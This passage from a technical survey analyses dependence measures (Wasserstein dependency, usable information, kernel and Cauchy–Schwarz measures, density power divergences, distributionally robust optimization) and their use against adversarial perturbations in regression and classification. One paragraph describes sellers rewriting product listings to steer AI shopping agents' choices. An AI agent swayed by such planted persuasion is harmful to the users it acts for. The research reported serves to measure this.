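$I_W$ depends on the choice of distance, including the units. In the example with $Y=X$, suppose both variables are lengths in metres. Expressing $Y$ in kilometres reduces $I_W$ from ⅓ to 1/3,000. Expressing it in millimetres leaves $I_W$ at ⅓, because moving $X$ now covers less distance than moving $Y$. For a model that predicts a price from a photograph, someone has to decide how many dollars equal a given change in the pixels.

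The Lipschitz limit is also hard to enforce. Ozair and colleagues used a gradient penalty, which discourages steep slopes at sampled points but doesn't limit them elsewhere. If the critic's slope reaches 2, the dual formula can return twice the true value, so the estimate is no longer a reliable lower bound. But enforcing the limit strictly can prevent networks with common activation functions from representing many 1-Lipschitz functions. Ozair and colleagues warn that their penalty may not work well on complex tasks.

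Finally, the amount of data needed grows quickly with dimension. An estimate computed directly from samples converges at the same $n^{-1/d}$ rate as the Wasserstein distance, which Chewi and colleagues note cannot be improved in general. Nies and colleagues found that the relevant dimension is the intrinsic dimension of the joint distribution, which can be lower than the apparent one, so a strong relation between the variables makes estimation easier. But the direct calculation matches $n$ real pairs with $n^2$ shuffled ones, so 1,000 examples give a billion possible moves. Resampling reduces this to about a million, though a sizeable bias remains in high dimensions.

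A neural critic reduces this problem by searching only the functions the network can represent. Its estimate then measures only the dependence the network can detect, which may be much less than $I_W$.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this restriction part of the definition. They start from a predictive family $\mathcal V$, a set of models that output a distribution over $Y$, such as all linear regressions or all networks of a given architecture. The usable information is the reduction in the best achievable loss when the models can see $X$:

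$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log f[\varnothing](y)]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log f[x](y)].$$

Here $f[\varnothing]$ is the prediction without any input. Every family $\mathcal V$ must include models that ignore $X$, so that using $X$ never increases the lowest achievable loss. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible model, $I_{\mathcal V}$ is the mutual information.

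#### Variance explained in regression

Suppose $\mathcal V$ contains linear models that output a Gaussian with a fixed variance of ½. The negative log-likelihood is then the squared error plus a constant. Without the input, the best prediction is the mean of $Y$, with an expected squared error of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. With the input, only the residual variance remains. The difference is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

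where $R^2$ is the share of variance that the regression explains. For $Y=X$ uniform between 0 and 1, this is 1/12, or about 0.083. Estimating it takes one ordinary regression and no critic.

Fixing the variance keeps the value finite. If the constant variance is also fitted, the usable information becomes $-\tfrac12\log(1-R^2)$, which doesn't depend on the units but is infinite for a perfect linear relation.

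With a fixed variance, the result can also exceed the mutual information. If two jointly Gaussian variables have $\mathrm{Var}(Y)=100$ and $R^2=0.5$, the mutual information is 0.35 nats but the formula above gives 50. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes usable information as smaller than mutual information for limited families. This is true for a classifier that can output the overall class frequencies, but it can be false in regression when the fixed variance is too small. In regression, it is therefore safer to interpret $I_{\mathcal V}$ as a reduction in loss than as an amount of information.

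#### What the samples guarantee

If every log-density in the family lies between $-B$ and $B$, the estimate from $N$ samples is, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, within

$$4\,\mathfrak R_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the true usable information. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise, and typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The guarantee does not conflict with the $\log n$ limit on mutual information, because under this assumption usable information can never exceed $2B$.

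Xu and colleagues work out the bound for linear regression with a variance of 1 and bounded weights. It depends on the lengths of the input and target vectors but not on their dimension. If those lengths are at most 1, the error with 10,000 samples is at most 0.35 nats, with 95% probability. This bound is loose, since the usable information cannot exceed 0.5 nats here. With a million samples, the bound falls to 0.035 nats.

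The estimates were more accurate than this in practice. Xu and colleagues tried to identify which variables in a synthetic dataset depended directly on which others. With Gaussian predictions, their method needed only about 100 samples in one simulation, and it made fewer mistakes than MINE, NWJ or InfoNCE. They also predicted which genes regulate which others from 660 measurements of 20 genes, using cubic polynomials with a fixed variance. This method outperformed four standard estimators of mutual information.

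### Processing can create usable information

Processing an input can never increase its mutual information with the target, but it can increase usable information. Suppose $X$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and $Y=X^2$. A linear regression on $X$ explains none of the variance in $Y$, so the usable information for linear models is zero. Squaring the input first makes the regression perfect and raises the usable information to 0.089. *Data Checklist* describes this as making existing information more usable rather than creating new information.

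This property suits representation learning, which would be pointless if only mutual information mattered. But it removes a step that other methods need. The derivation of maximum-entropy augmentation relied on the rule that a predicted label cannot carry more information about the image than the representation does. This rule can fail for usable information, so we can't repair the derivation for regression by replacing mutual information with usable information.

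Usable information also depends on direction. If the family includes quadratic functions, $X$ predicts $X^2$ perfectly, but $X^2$ gives no information about the sign of $X$, and the best prediction of $X$ is always zero.

The choice of family matters most when training is meant to remove information. Some fairness methods train an encoder so that a second network cannot predict a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from the representation. Xu and colleagues showed that this amounts to minimizing usable information for that network's family. On three standard datasets, the encoders hid the attribute from the family used in training, but networks from other families could still recover it.

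### The decodable information bottleneck

The ordinary information bottleneck has the same weakness in reverse. It can keep information about the target in a form that the final classifier cannot read. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, replaced both of its mutual-information terms with usable information. Their encoder produces a representation $Z$ that minimizes

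$$-I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)+\beta\,I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to N).$$

$N$ stands for arbitrary labels that split examples of the same class into groups. For photographs of cats and dogs, the algorithm assigns random labels to the cats and trains an extra classifier to predict them, then does the same for the dogs. It reverses the gradient from these classifiers before passing it to the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the random labels unpredictable. If no classifier in $\mathcal V$ can tell one cat from another, none can classify the training cats correctly but misclassify new ones.

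Dubois and colleagues tested this by searching for the worst classifier that fitted the training data. Its test loss was 10.23 without regularization, 1.90 with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and 1.41 with their method. Using a larger family for the extra classifiers than for the final one raised the loss to 1.94. When they trained the classifier normally instead of searching for the worst one, their method did slightly worse than dropout.

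The adversary here chooses a classifier and does not alter the images, so the results are not evidence about adversarial perturbations. The theory also assumes a finite set of labels. With a continuous target, few examples share a value, so there would be no groups to split. One could bin similar targets together, but the encoder would then learn to discard the differences within each bin, which a regression model needs.

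### Either measure as an adversary's objective

Zhao and colleagues suggested using the Wasserstein dependency measure to extend their method to regression, but no published work appears to have used either that measure or usable information as the objective for an adversarial perturbation. The closest method to using the Wasserstein measure is in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019). Its adversary perturbs a batch of images to maximize the transport distance between their features and those of the clean images. That distance measures how far the features move rather than how strongly two variables depend on each other.

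An adversary that moves each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can change $I_W$ between inputs and targets by at most $2\varepsilon$. This makes the measure stable, but it can also hide serious damage. Suppose the input is 0.01 when the target is 1 and −0.01 when the target is −1. A perturbation of 0.01 can move every input to zero and erase all information about the target, but $I_W$ falls only from 0.01 to 0. Measuring distance between learned features would avoid this problem if the features separated the two inputs widely.

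The nearest work on usable information concerns text written for AI agents. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) describe a seller who changes a product listing to maximize the information a language model can use about the decision the seller wants, without making the listing much less informative for people. They estimate that Etsy listings contained 0.143 bits more usable information about an AI agent's choices after the release of ChatGPT. They measure this change but do not train a model to resist it.

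An adversary that lowers usable information differs from an ordinary one because the model can refit to the perturbed data. Suppose $x$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, $y=x$, and the adversary can move each input by 0.5. Moving every input towards zero gives the model $\hat y=x$ a squared error of 0.25. But the refitted model $\hat y=2x$ makes no error, so this attack removes no usable information. A better attack moves a randomly chosen quarter of the inputs away from zero and the rest towards it. The best linear model for the perturbed data is still $\hat y=x$, with an error of 0.25, and the usable information falls from 1 to 0.75.

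Ordinary adversarial training also ends up at $\hat y=x$ in this example, with the same worst-case error of 0.25. The results match because squared error is convex in the weights of a linear model, so the worst-case error is the same whether the model or a randomizing adversary chooses first. For linear regression, ordinary adversarial training therefore maximizes the worst-case usable information. With neural networks, the two problems can have different solutions, and adversarial training then maximizes only a lower bound on this information, as it does for mutual information. Maximizing the usable information directly would require refitting a network for every candidate perturbation of the dataset.

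## Quadratic and kernel measures

Limiting the critic makes dependence easier to estimate, but it still requires training a critic or refitting a model. A measure that uses products of probabilities instead of their logarithms can avoid both, because averaging over pairs of examples is enough to estimate it.

### Counting pairs that agree

Two independent draws from the same distribution agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, so the share of agreeing pairs in a sample is an unbiased estimate of this sum. Shannon entropy has no unbiased estimator, because the expected value of any estimate from $n$ draws is a polynomial in the probabilities, and $-p\log p$ is not a polynomial.

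The sum of squares belongs to a family of entropies that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961:

$$H_\alpha(P)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_k p_k^\alpha.$$

Rényi entropy approaches Shannon entropy as the order $\alpha$ approaches 1, and at order 2 it is $-\log\sum_k p_k^2$. For the prediction $(0.9,\,0.1)$, the order-2 entropy is 0.20 nats and the Shannon entropy is 0.33 nats. Yu and colleagues stress that the logarithm is outside the sum, unlike in Shannon entropy, which greatly affects estimation.

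Valiant and Valiant proved in 2011 that estimating Shannon entropy to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of $k/\log k$ draws when there are $k$ possible symbols. Acharya, Orlitsky and colleagues showed in 2015 that estimating order-2 Rényi entropy takes only about $\sqrt k$. For a million symbols, these are roughly 72,000 and 1,000 draws, before constant factors. If the symbols are equally likely, 10,000 draws form 50 million pairs, and in about 50 of them both draws are the same symbol. The order-2 estimate is then typically within 0.14 nats of the truth, even though 99% of the symbols never appear in the sample.

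Order-2 entropy is easier to estimate because rare outcomes hardly affect it. Suppose one symbol has probability ½ and a million others split the rest equally. The order-2 entropy is 1.4 nats, almost all of it determined by the common symbol, while the Shannon entropy is 7.6 nats. Spreading probability more evenly among unlikely outcomes therefore does little to help an adversary raise the order-2 entropy.

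### From symbols to densities

Two draws of a continuous variable almost never coincide, so we count near matches instead. A kernel gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

$$\kappa(y,y')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(y-y')^2}{2h^2}\Big).$$

The width $h$ sets how close two values must be to count as a match. Averaging the kernel over all pairs in a sample estimates $\int p(y)^2\,dy$, up to a constant that cancels in the measures below.

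This estimate is biased because it smooths the density. For a standard Gaussian, the true integral is 0.282. After correcting for the constant, the average over pairs of different points has an expected value of 0.281 at $h=0.1$ but 0.230 at $h=1$. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* shows that the bias grows with $h^2$ and with the curvature of the density. The paper also derives a variance proportional to $1/N^2$ for $N$ samples by treating the $N^2$ pairs as independent. But many pairs share a point, so the variance generally falls only as $1/N$, and halving the typical error takes four times as much data.

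Pairwise kernels could provide the entropy term that maximum-entropy augmentation lacks in regression. The order-2 entropy of a single Gaussian prediction, $\log(2\sqrt\pi\,\sigma)$, still does not depend on its mean. But the entropy of the predictions pooled over a batch depends on their means, and $-\log$ of the kernel averaged over pairs of predictions estimates it with usable gradients. An adversary that raises this entropy would push the predictions apart, but would not necessarily make the model less certain about each one.

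### The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $(\int pq)^2$ is at most $\int p^2\int q^2$, with equality for two densities only when they are the same. The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence measures the gap:

$$D_{\mathrm{CS}}(p,q)=-\log\frac{\big(\int p\,q\big)^2}{\int p^2\int q^2}.$$

It is symmetric, and it is infinite only when the two densities do not overlap at all. With samples from both, its estimate needs three averages of the kernel, one over pairs within the first sample, one over pairs within the second and one over mixed pairs:

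$$\hat D_{\mathrm{CS}}=\log\overline{\kappa}_{pp}+\log\overline{\kappa}_{qq}-2\log\overline{\kappa}_{pq}.$$

For the class predictions $(0.9,\,0.1)$ and $(0.6,\,0.4)$, sums replace the integrals and the divergence is 0.237, close to the KL divergence of 0.226. For two Gaussians it is

$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}+\log\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

If the variances are equal, this reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/2\sigma^2$, which is the KL divergence. Replacing KL with Cauchy–Schwarz in virtual adversarial training would therefore change nothing for a regression network with fixed variance.

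The symmetry of the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is a disadvantage when the network also predicts a variance. Suppose a perturbation shifts the mean by 5 and both predictions start with $\sigma=1$. Widening the perturbed prediction to $\sigma=5.1$ reduces the divergence from 12.5 to 1.9. With KL, putting the perturbed prediction first avoids this drop, but Cauchy–Schwarz gives the same value in either order.

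Many texts define the divergence with an extra factor of ½, which can cause errors. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* states, using the definition above, that the divergence never exceeds KL for Gaussians, but the proof in its appendix uses the halved version. If the first Gaussian has $\sigma=1$, the second has $\sigma=2$ and the means are 5 apart, KL is 3.4, the full Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is 5.2 and the halved version is 2.6.

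#### Mixtures of Gaussians

The divergence also has a closed form for mixtures, because the integral of a product of two Gaussians is itself a Gaussian density:

$$\int \mathcal N(y;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)\,dy=\mathcal N(\mu_i-\mu_j;\,0,\,\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2).$$

Each of the three integrals becomes a weighted sum of such terms over pairs of components. Unlike the component-by-component shortcut for KL, these sums do not depend on the order in which the network lists its components.

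For the car that can pass an obstacle on either side, the predicted mixture has narrow components at −1 and 1. If a perturbation changes their weights from $(0.5,\,0.5)$ to $(0.9,\,0.1)$, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is 0.49 and the KL divergence is 0.51. The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence can be computed without sampling, since each integral here involves only four products of Gaussians. Avoiding sampling is probably its clearest practical advantage for a regression model that outputs mixtures.

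### Three measures of dependence

The same pairwise averages can measure how strongly an input $x$ depends on its representation $t$. For a batch of $N$ examples, let $K_{ij}$ be the kernel between inputs $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ the kernel between their representations. Three averages are enough:

$$a=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij},\qquad b=\frac1{N^4}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\sum_{q,r}L_{qr},\qquad c=\frac1{N^3}\sum_{i,j,q}K_{ij}L_{iq}.$$

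If similar inputs have similar representations, $a$ is larger than $b$. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) and the Cauchy–Schwarz quadratic mutual information combine the averages differently:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=a+b-2c,\qquad I_{\mathrm{CS}}=\log a+\log b-2\log c.$$

HSIC uses a kernel to map the joint distribution and the product of the marginals to two points in a space of functions, then takes the squared distance between them. Quadratic mutual information is the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence between the same two distributions, which depends only on the angle between the two points.

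Matrix-based Rényi entropy works with the kernel matrix itself. Dividing $K$ by $N$ gives a matrix $A$ whose eigenvalues sum to one, like probabilities, and the entropy formula then applies to the eigenvalues. At order 2 it simplifies to

$$H_2(A)=-\log\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2.$$

The joint entropy uses the matrix with entries $K_{ij}L_{ij}/N$. Mutual information is the sum of the two separate entropies minus the joint one.

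Three inputs at 0, 1 and 2 are enough to compute all of these by hand. With $h=1$, the kernel is 0.607 between neighbours and 0.135 between the two ends. If the representation copies the input, then $a=0.501$, $b=0.401$ and $c=0.406$, which gives the first row of the table.

| Representations of 0, 1 and 2 | HSIC | Quadratic mutual information | Matrix-based mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
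| 0, 1, 2 | 0.089 | 0.196 | 0.450 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.099 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three equally likely inputs, Shannon mutual information would be 1.10, 0.64 and 0 nats for the three representations. The kernel measures are lower because neighbouring values count as partial matches. They also fall further for the second representation because it gives the two most distant inputs the same value.

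Computing the average $b$ directly takes $N^4$ products, but summing each matrix first reduces the work to $N^2$. This is the same number of pairs that InfoNCE scores, but without having to train a critic. Matrix-based entropy of order 2 also takes $N^2$ operations, while other orders generally require the eigenvalues, and the number of operations needed to compute them grows as $N^3$.

### How the estimates fail

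The kernel width $h$ affects these measures more than anything else. If $h$ is very large, every pair matches and all three measures are zero. If $h$ is very small, each example matches only itself, and both versions of mutual information equal $\log N$ for any data, even when the variables are independent.

Between these extremes, the value depends on the width $h$. Suppose $x$ and $t$ are the same standard Gaussian variable, so their Shannon mutual information is infinite. With unlimited data, quadratic mutual information is 0.18 nats at $h=1$, 2.0 at $h=0.1$ and 4.3 at $h=0.01$. The exact Cauchy–Schwarz divergence between the joint density and the product of the marginals is also infinite, and only the smoothing makes the estimate finite. It is therefore safer to compare two values at the same width than to interpret one as an amount of information.

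A poorly chosen kernel width causes much larger errors in high dimensions. With 128 pairs of independent ten-dimensional standard Gaussians and $h=1$, the estimated quadratic mutual information is about 4.0 nats instead of zero, because the kernel is near zero between most different points and the diagonal of each kernel matrix dominates the averages. Widening the kernel to $h=\sqrt{10}$ reduces the error to about 0.02 nats, but also makes the measure less sensitive to fine detail.

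Even similar images can have a kernel value close to zero. At $h=1$, for example, two face images that differ by 0.1 in each of 8,281 pixels have a kernel value of about $10^{-18}$. If this is true of every pair of different inputs, the formula for quadratic mutual information reduces to $-\log$ of the average kernel value between representations. An encoder can then lower this quantity by moving all the representations closer together, regardless of the inputs.

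Small batches cause a related bias. Each example matches itself perfectly, and these self-matches make up $1/N$ of the pairs in $a$. Leaving them out gives unbiased versions of the averages and of HSIC, but the other measures take a logarithm, which makes them biased again and can even make them undefined. For example, 1,000 draws from a million equally likely symbols have a 61% chance of containing no matching pair, in which case the estimated order-2 entropy is infinite.

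A neural estimator could learn which features to compare in high dimensions, but *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* found no dual formula for the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence that would let a critic estimate it.

### A kernel information bottleneck for regression

The same paper builds an information bottleneck for regression from these measures. It minimizes

$$D_{\mathrm{CS}}\big(p(y|x),\,q_\theta(\hat y|x)\big)+\beta\,I_{\mathrm{CS}}(x;t).$$

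The prediction term replaces squared error, and the compression term replaces the Shannon mutual information between the input and its representation $t$. The method is a regularizer and trains only on clean inputs, without an adversary.

#### Comparing conditional distributions

The prediction term compares the distribution of the true output $y$ given $x$ with that of the prediction $\hat y$. Most inputs occur only once, so the estimator borrows information from their neighbours. With $K_{ji}$ as the kernel between inputs, define

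$$S(u,v)=\sum_j\frac{\sum_i K_{ji}\,\kappa(u_j,v_i)}{\big(\sum_i K_{ji}\big)^2}.$$

The estimated divergence is $\log S(y,y)+\log S(\hat y,\hat y)-2\log S(\hat y,y)$, which does not assume that the errors are Gaussian. An alternative based on the distance underlying HSIC requires inverting a matrix and choosing an extra constant. Its error also fluctuated much more during training on house prices.

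If the kernel on the inputs is very narrow, the divergence compares each prediction only with its own label, and for small errors it equals the mean squared error divided by $h^2$. With a wider kernel, the two losses can disagree. Suppose the true output is 0 at $x=0$, 1 and 2. One model predicts 0.5 everywhere, while another predicts 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Both have a mean squared error of 0.25. At $h=1$, the divergence is 0.25 for the constant model but only 0.08 for the oscillating one, because the errors at neighbouring inputs partly cancel.

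This complicates the paper's argument that the loss makes predictions at nearby inputs similar. That argument considers only $S(\hat y,y)$, but the term $\log S(\hat y,\hat y)$ rewards spreading predictions apart. On house prices, distances between inputs did correlate more strongly with distances between predictions for the network trained with this loss than for one trained with squared error. The smoothing may therefore be common in practice, but the loss does not guarantee it.

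#### Errors on six datasets

The experiments compared the Cauchy–Schwarz bottleneck with five others, four based on bounds on Shannon mutual information and one on HSIC. The single-step attack could change each input value by 0.1, or by 1/255 for images. The second attack took five steps of size 0.1 and could change each value by up to 0.3 in total. The table gives the root mean squared error of the Cauchy–Schwarz bottleneck, followed by that of the best of the other five in each case.

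| Target | Clean inputs | Single-step attack | Five-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.244 / 0.251 | 0.635 / 0.641 | 0.755 / 0.732 |
| Household appliance energy | 0.054 / 0.058 | 0.290 / 0.385 | 0.402 / 0.463 |
| Air pollution in Beijing | 0.020 / 0.021 | 0.278 / 0.311 | 0.324 / 0.349 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.392 / 0.414 | 1.478 / 1.487 | 1.786 / 1.840 |
| Rotation of handwritten digits | 3.765 / 3.926 | 5.023 / 5.413 | 6.543 / 6.813 |
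| Age from a face | 8.552 / 8.673 | 10.824 / 11.056 | 12.058 / 12.654 |

The Cauchy–Schwarz bottleneck had the lowest error in 11 of the 12 attack comparisons. The exception was the five-step attack on house prices, where a bottleneck based on an upper bound on Shannon mutual information had an error of 0.732, compared with 0.755 for the Cauchy–Schwarz bottleneck. Under the single-step attack, the Cauchy–Schwarz bottleneck's error was 25% lower than the best competing method's for appliance energy, but less than 1% lower for house prices and bicycle rentals. The attack results have no standard deviations.

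None of these networks is robust in absolute terms. The five-step attack tripled the error on house prices and raised the error on appliance energy more than sevenfold. The attack comparison includes neither adversarial training nor a plain network trained with squared error, so it ranks the bottlenecks without showing how much protection any of them adds.

It is also unclear which part of the objective helps under attack. On clean house-price data, using the Cauchy–Schwarz prediction term in each of the five rival methods reduced their errors by 0.002 to 0.004. In a separate test predicting age from brain scans, the prediction term alone reduced the mean absolute error from 0.079 to 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding compression left it at 0.067. Some evidence favours compression, since lower quadratic mutual information went with a smaller gap between training and test error across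 nearly a hundred networks, but the rank correlation was only 0.3 on synthetic data and 0.4 on house prices.

#### The robustness guarantee

The paper also proves a link between the compression term and adversarial perturbations. It starts from a bound that Wang, Jian and colleagues published in 2021. For a perturbation $\delta$ that changes each input value by at most $r$, the average change in the network's output satisfies

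$$\mathbb E\,|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_\theta(x)|\;\le\;C\,r\,\mathrm{HSIC}(x;t)+o(r).$$

If the representation depends weakly on the input, small perturbations cannot change the output much on average. The new proposition replaces HSIC with an increasing function of $I_{\mathrm{CS}}$ and holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows.

The bound relies on strong assumptions. The inputs must follow a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates of equal variance, and the network and kernel functions must be bounded. $C$ depends on the number of inputs and contains an unspecified factor, so the bound gives no numerical guarantee for a trained network. As written, the bound also averages over inputs for a fixed $\delta$, whereas a real attacker chooses a different perturbation for each input.

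The step from HSIC to $I_{\mathrm{CS}}$ also requires that $a$ and $b$ be equal. If $x$ and $t$ are single numbers that are jointly Gaussian, $a$ and $b$ are equal only when $x$ and $t$ are independent, which makes the representation useless. For other cases, the paper argues that the logarithms only rescale the gradients of the three averages, so lowering $I_{\mathrm{CS}}$ must lower HSIC. But each gradient is rescaled by a different factor, which can change the direction of their sum. A simulation in the paper agreed with the claim but cannot establish it in general. The attack results are better evidence for the method than this proposition.

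#### HSIC for classifiers

Wang, Jian and colleagues developed their bound for image classifiers. They added two HSIC terms per hidden layer to the cross-entropy loss, one to lower the layer's dependence on the image and one to raise its dependence on the label. This improved accuracy under attack, both with and without adversarial examples in training, and kept accuracy on clean images competitive. Ma, Lewis and Kleijn had already used a similar objective in 2020 to train classifiers layer by layer without backpropagation.

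Class labels suit HSIC well because two labels either match or they don't, so the label kernel needs no width. Regression requires choosing a width for the target kernel, which determines how large a difference between two targets counts as a near match. The HSIC bottleneck was still the best competing method in the regression comparison for air pollution under both attacks, and for appliance energy under the single-step attack.

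### Density power divergences

Quadratic measures can also fit a model without estimating the density of the data. The density power divergence from the data density $g$ to the model density $f$ is

$$d_\beta(g,f)=\int\Big[f^{1+\beta}-\Big(1+\frac1\beta\Big)f^\beta g+\frac1\beta g^{1+\beta}\Big]dy.$$

The density power divergence between the data density $g$ and the model density $f$ is $\int \left[ f^{1+\beta} - (1+\tfrac{1}{\beta}) f^\beta g + \tfrac{1}{\beta} g^{1+\beta} \right] dx$, with $\beta > 0$. As $\beta$ approaches 0 it becomes the KL divergence, and at $\beta=1$ it is the integral of $(f-g)^2$. The first term depends only on the model. The second contains an average of $f^\beta$ over the data, which the training examples estimate directly. The third contains the unknown density $g$ but does not depend on the model's weights, so training can ignore it and does not need a kernel.

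#### Regression with corrupted outputs

Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, use this divergence as the training loss. For Gaussian errors, an example with residual $r=y-\mu(x)$ influences the weight update in proportion to

$$r\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\beta r^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

With squared error the influence is $r$, so a residual of five standard deviations counts five times as much as a residual of one. At $\beta=0.5$, it counts about 1/80 as much. Larger values of $\beta$ give more protection against outliers but make training less efficient on clean data. Training alternates between updating the network's weights and updating $\sigma$.

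Ghosh and Jana prove that, for $0 < \beta \le 1$, the fitted predictions and $\sigma$ stay finite with up to half the training outputs corrupted. Under squared error, any positive share of corrupted outputs can drive them to infinity. The proof assumes that the model is correct for the uncorrupted data and that the corrupted outputs tend to infinity, so it gives little assurance about outputs that are wrong but plausible. Finite predictions can also still be inaccurate. The theorem applies to the best possible fit, but the training algorithm is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point. In most of their simulations and real-data tests, the method made predictions more stable than existing robust losses did.

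#### Classifiers under attack

For classifiers, researchers have used the S-divergence, which adds a second parameter $\lambda$ to the density power divergence and equals it at $\lambda=0$. Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, tested it with wrong labels and with perturbed images. On clean handwritten digits, it reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.2% for cross-entropy. As they corrupted up to half the training labels, accuracy with cross-entropy fell steadily, while accuracy with the S-divergence held up well on three image datasets when $\beta$ was small and $\lambda$ was negative.

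The attack results are weak evidence about the loss. Jana and Ghosh created perturbed digits by attacking a separate small network, not the classifiers under test. They trained their classifiers on those images and tested them on images perturbed in the same way. Under projected gradient descent, the best S-divergence classifier scored 99.6% and cross-entropy scored 99.5%. The cross-entropy classifier's accuracy on clean digits fell to 65.2%, so it had probably learned to recognize patterns in the perturbations, which depend on the digit in the original image.

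Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, ran a more direct test. They trained classifiers on unperturbed images with nine different losses, then attacked each classifier with a single gradient step that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The S-divergence classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97.9% to 80.6%, though another robust loss did better. On images of tissue samples, accuracy collapsed for every loss. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that robust losses do not protect against adversarial perturbations without adversarial training. A stronger, multi-step attack would probably have lowered accuracy further.

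The S-divergence classifier had the highest accuracy under attack on a third dataset, images of skin lesions. Accuracy is a poor guide there, because a classifier that always predicts the most common lesion scores 66.9% with or without an attack. The S-divergence classifier scored 73.3% on clean images, only 6.4 points more.

Protection from corrupted training data and protection from perturbed test inputs can conflict. A robust loss gives little influence to an example with a very large error, on the assumption that the example is probably wrong. In adversarial training, such an example is a successful attack with a correct label, and the model needs to learn from it. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, an example's influence peaks at a residual of 1.4, and an attack that raises the residual from 1 to 4 cuts that influence by more than 90%. Majumdar and colleagues suggest combining the S-divergence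 with adversarial training. That would require a $\beta$ small enough that the perturbed inputs on which the model fails most badly still affect the update.

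## Divergences that limit how far the data may shift

A density power divergence reduces the influence of examples with large errors. Distributionally robust optimization with an f-divergence does the opposite, because the adversary shifts the data towards the examples on which the model does worst. The f-divergence measures the distance between the observed data distribution $P$ and the shifted distribution $Q$, and is not part of the loss. The adversary's budget $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed.

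### Reweighting the observed examples

Suppose the model has losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ on the $n$ training examples. Let $r_i$ be the weight that $Q$ gives to example $i$, relative to its original share of $1/n$. The adversary solves

$$\max_{r\ge0}\;\frac1n\sum_i r_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_i f(r_i)\le\rho,\quad\frac1n\sum_i r_i=1.$$

To get the dual, attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the budget and another, $\nu$, to the condition that the weights average to one. The weights then no longer constrain each other, so each $r_i$ can be maximized separately:

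$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\,\nu}\;\Big\{\lambda\rho+\nu+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i f^*\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\nu}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\},\qquad f^*(s)=\max_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\}.$$

A search over all reweightings of the dataset becomes a search over two numbers. For the KL divergence, $\nu$ has a closed form, which leaves

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big\},$$

and the worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$.

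The inputs appear in these formulas only through their current losses, so the adversary never creates a new input. With KL or chi-squared, it could not do so within a finite budget, because the divergence becomes infinite when a new input gets any probability. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon stay finite, so they would let the adversary put a little probability on any input, however far from the data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, therefore exclude new inputs by definition.

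### Why the ranking of classifiers stays the same

Hu and colleagues asked what this adversary does to a classifier's error rate. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the adversary can only move weight from correct examples to mistakes. Because $f$ is convex, weighting two mistakes differently uses up budget without raising the error. The worst-case error $e'$ therefore depends only on the ordinary error $e$ and the budget. For KL it is the larger solution of

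$$e'\log\frac{e'}{e}+(1-e')\log\frac{1-e'}{1-e}=\rho.$$

With $\rho=0.1$, an ordinary error of 0.10 becomes a worst-case error of about 0.26, because each mistake counts 2.6 times as much as before and each correct example 0.83 times as much. An ordinary error of 0.05 becomes 0.17, and 0.20 becomes 0.40.

The worst-case error rises with the ordinary error until the worst-case error reaches 1, which here happens at an ordinary error of 0.905. Below that point, the same classifier has the lowest value of both, so choosing a model or a regularization weight by worst-case error gives the same choice as ignoring the shift.

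#### Cross-entropy and other surrogate losses

Training uses a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy instead of the 0–1 loss, and the ranking by cross-entropy can change. Hu and colleagues proved two weaker results for surrogates.

If the model can represent any function and the data distribution is known, robust training with common losses, including cross-entropy, has a solution that predicts the most likely class under the original distribution. For example, 60% of the examples at some input might be cats and the rest dogs. A model that favours "cat" has a higher loss on the dogs, so the adversary gives the dogs more weight. If the dogs came to outweigh the cats, the best prediction would become "dog", the cats would have the higher loss, and the adversary would move the weight back. The adversary can therefore make the model less confident in "cat" but can't change its prediction to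 "dog".

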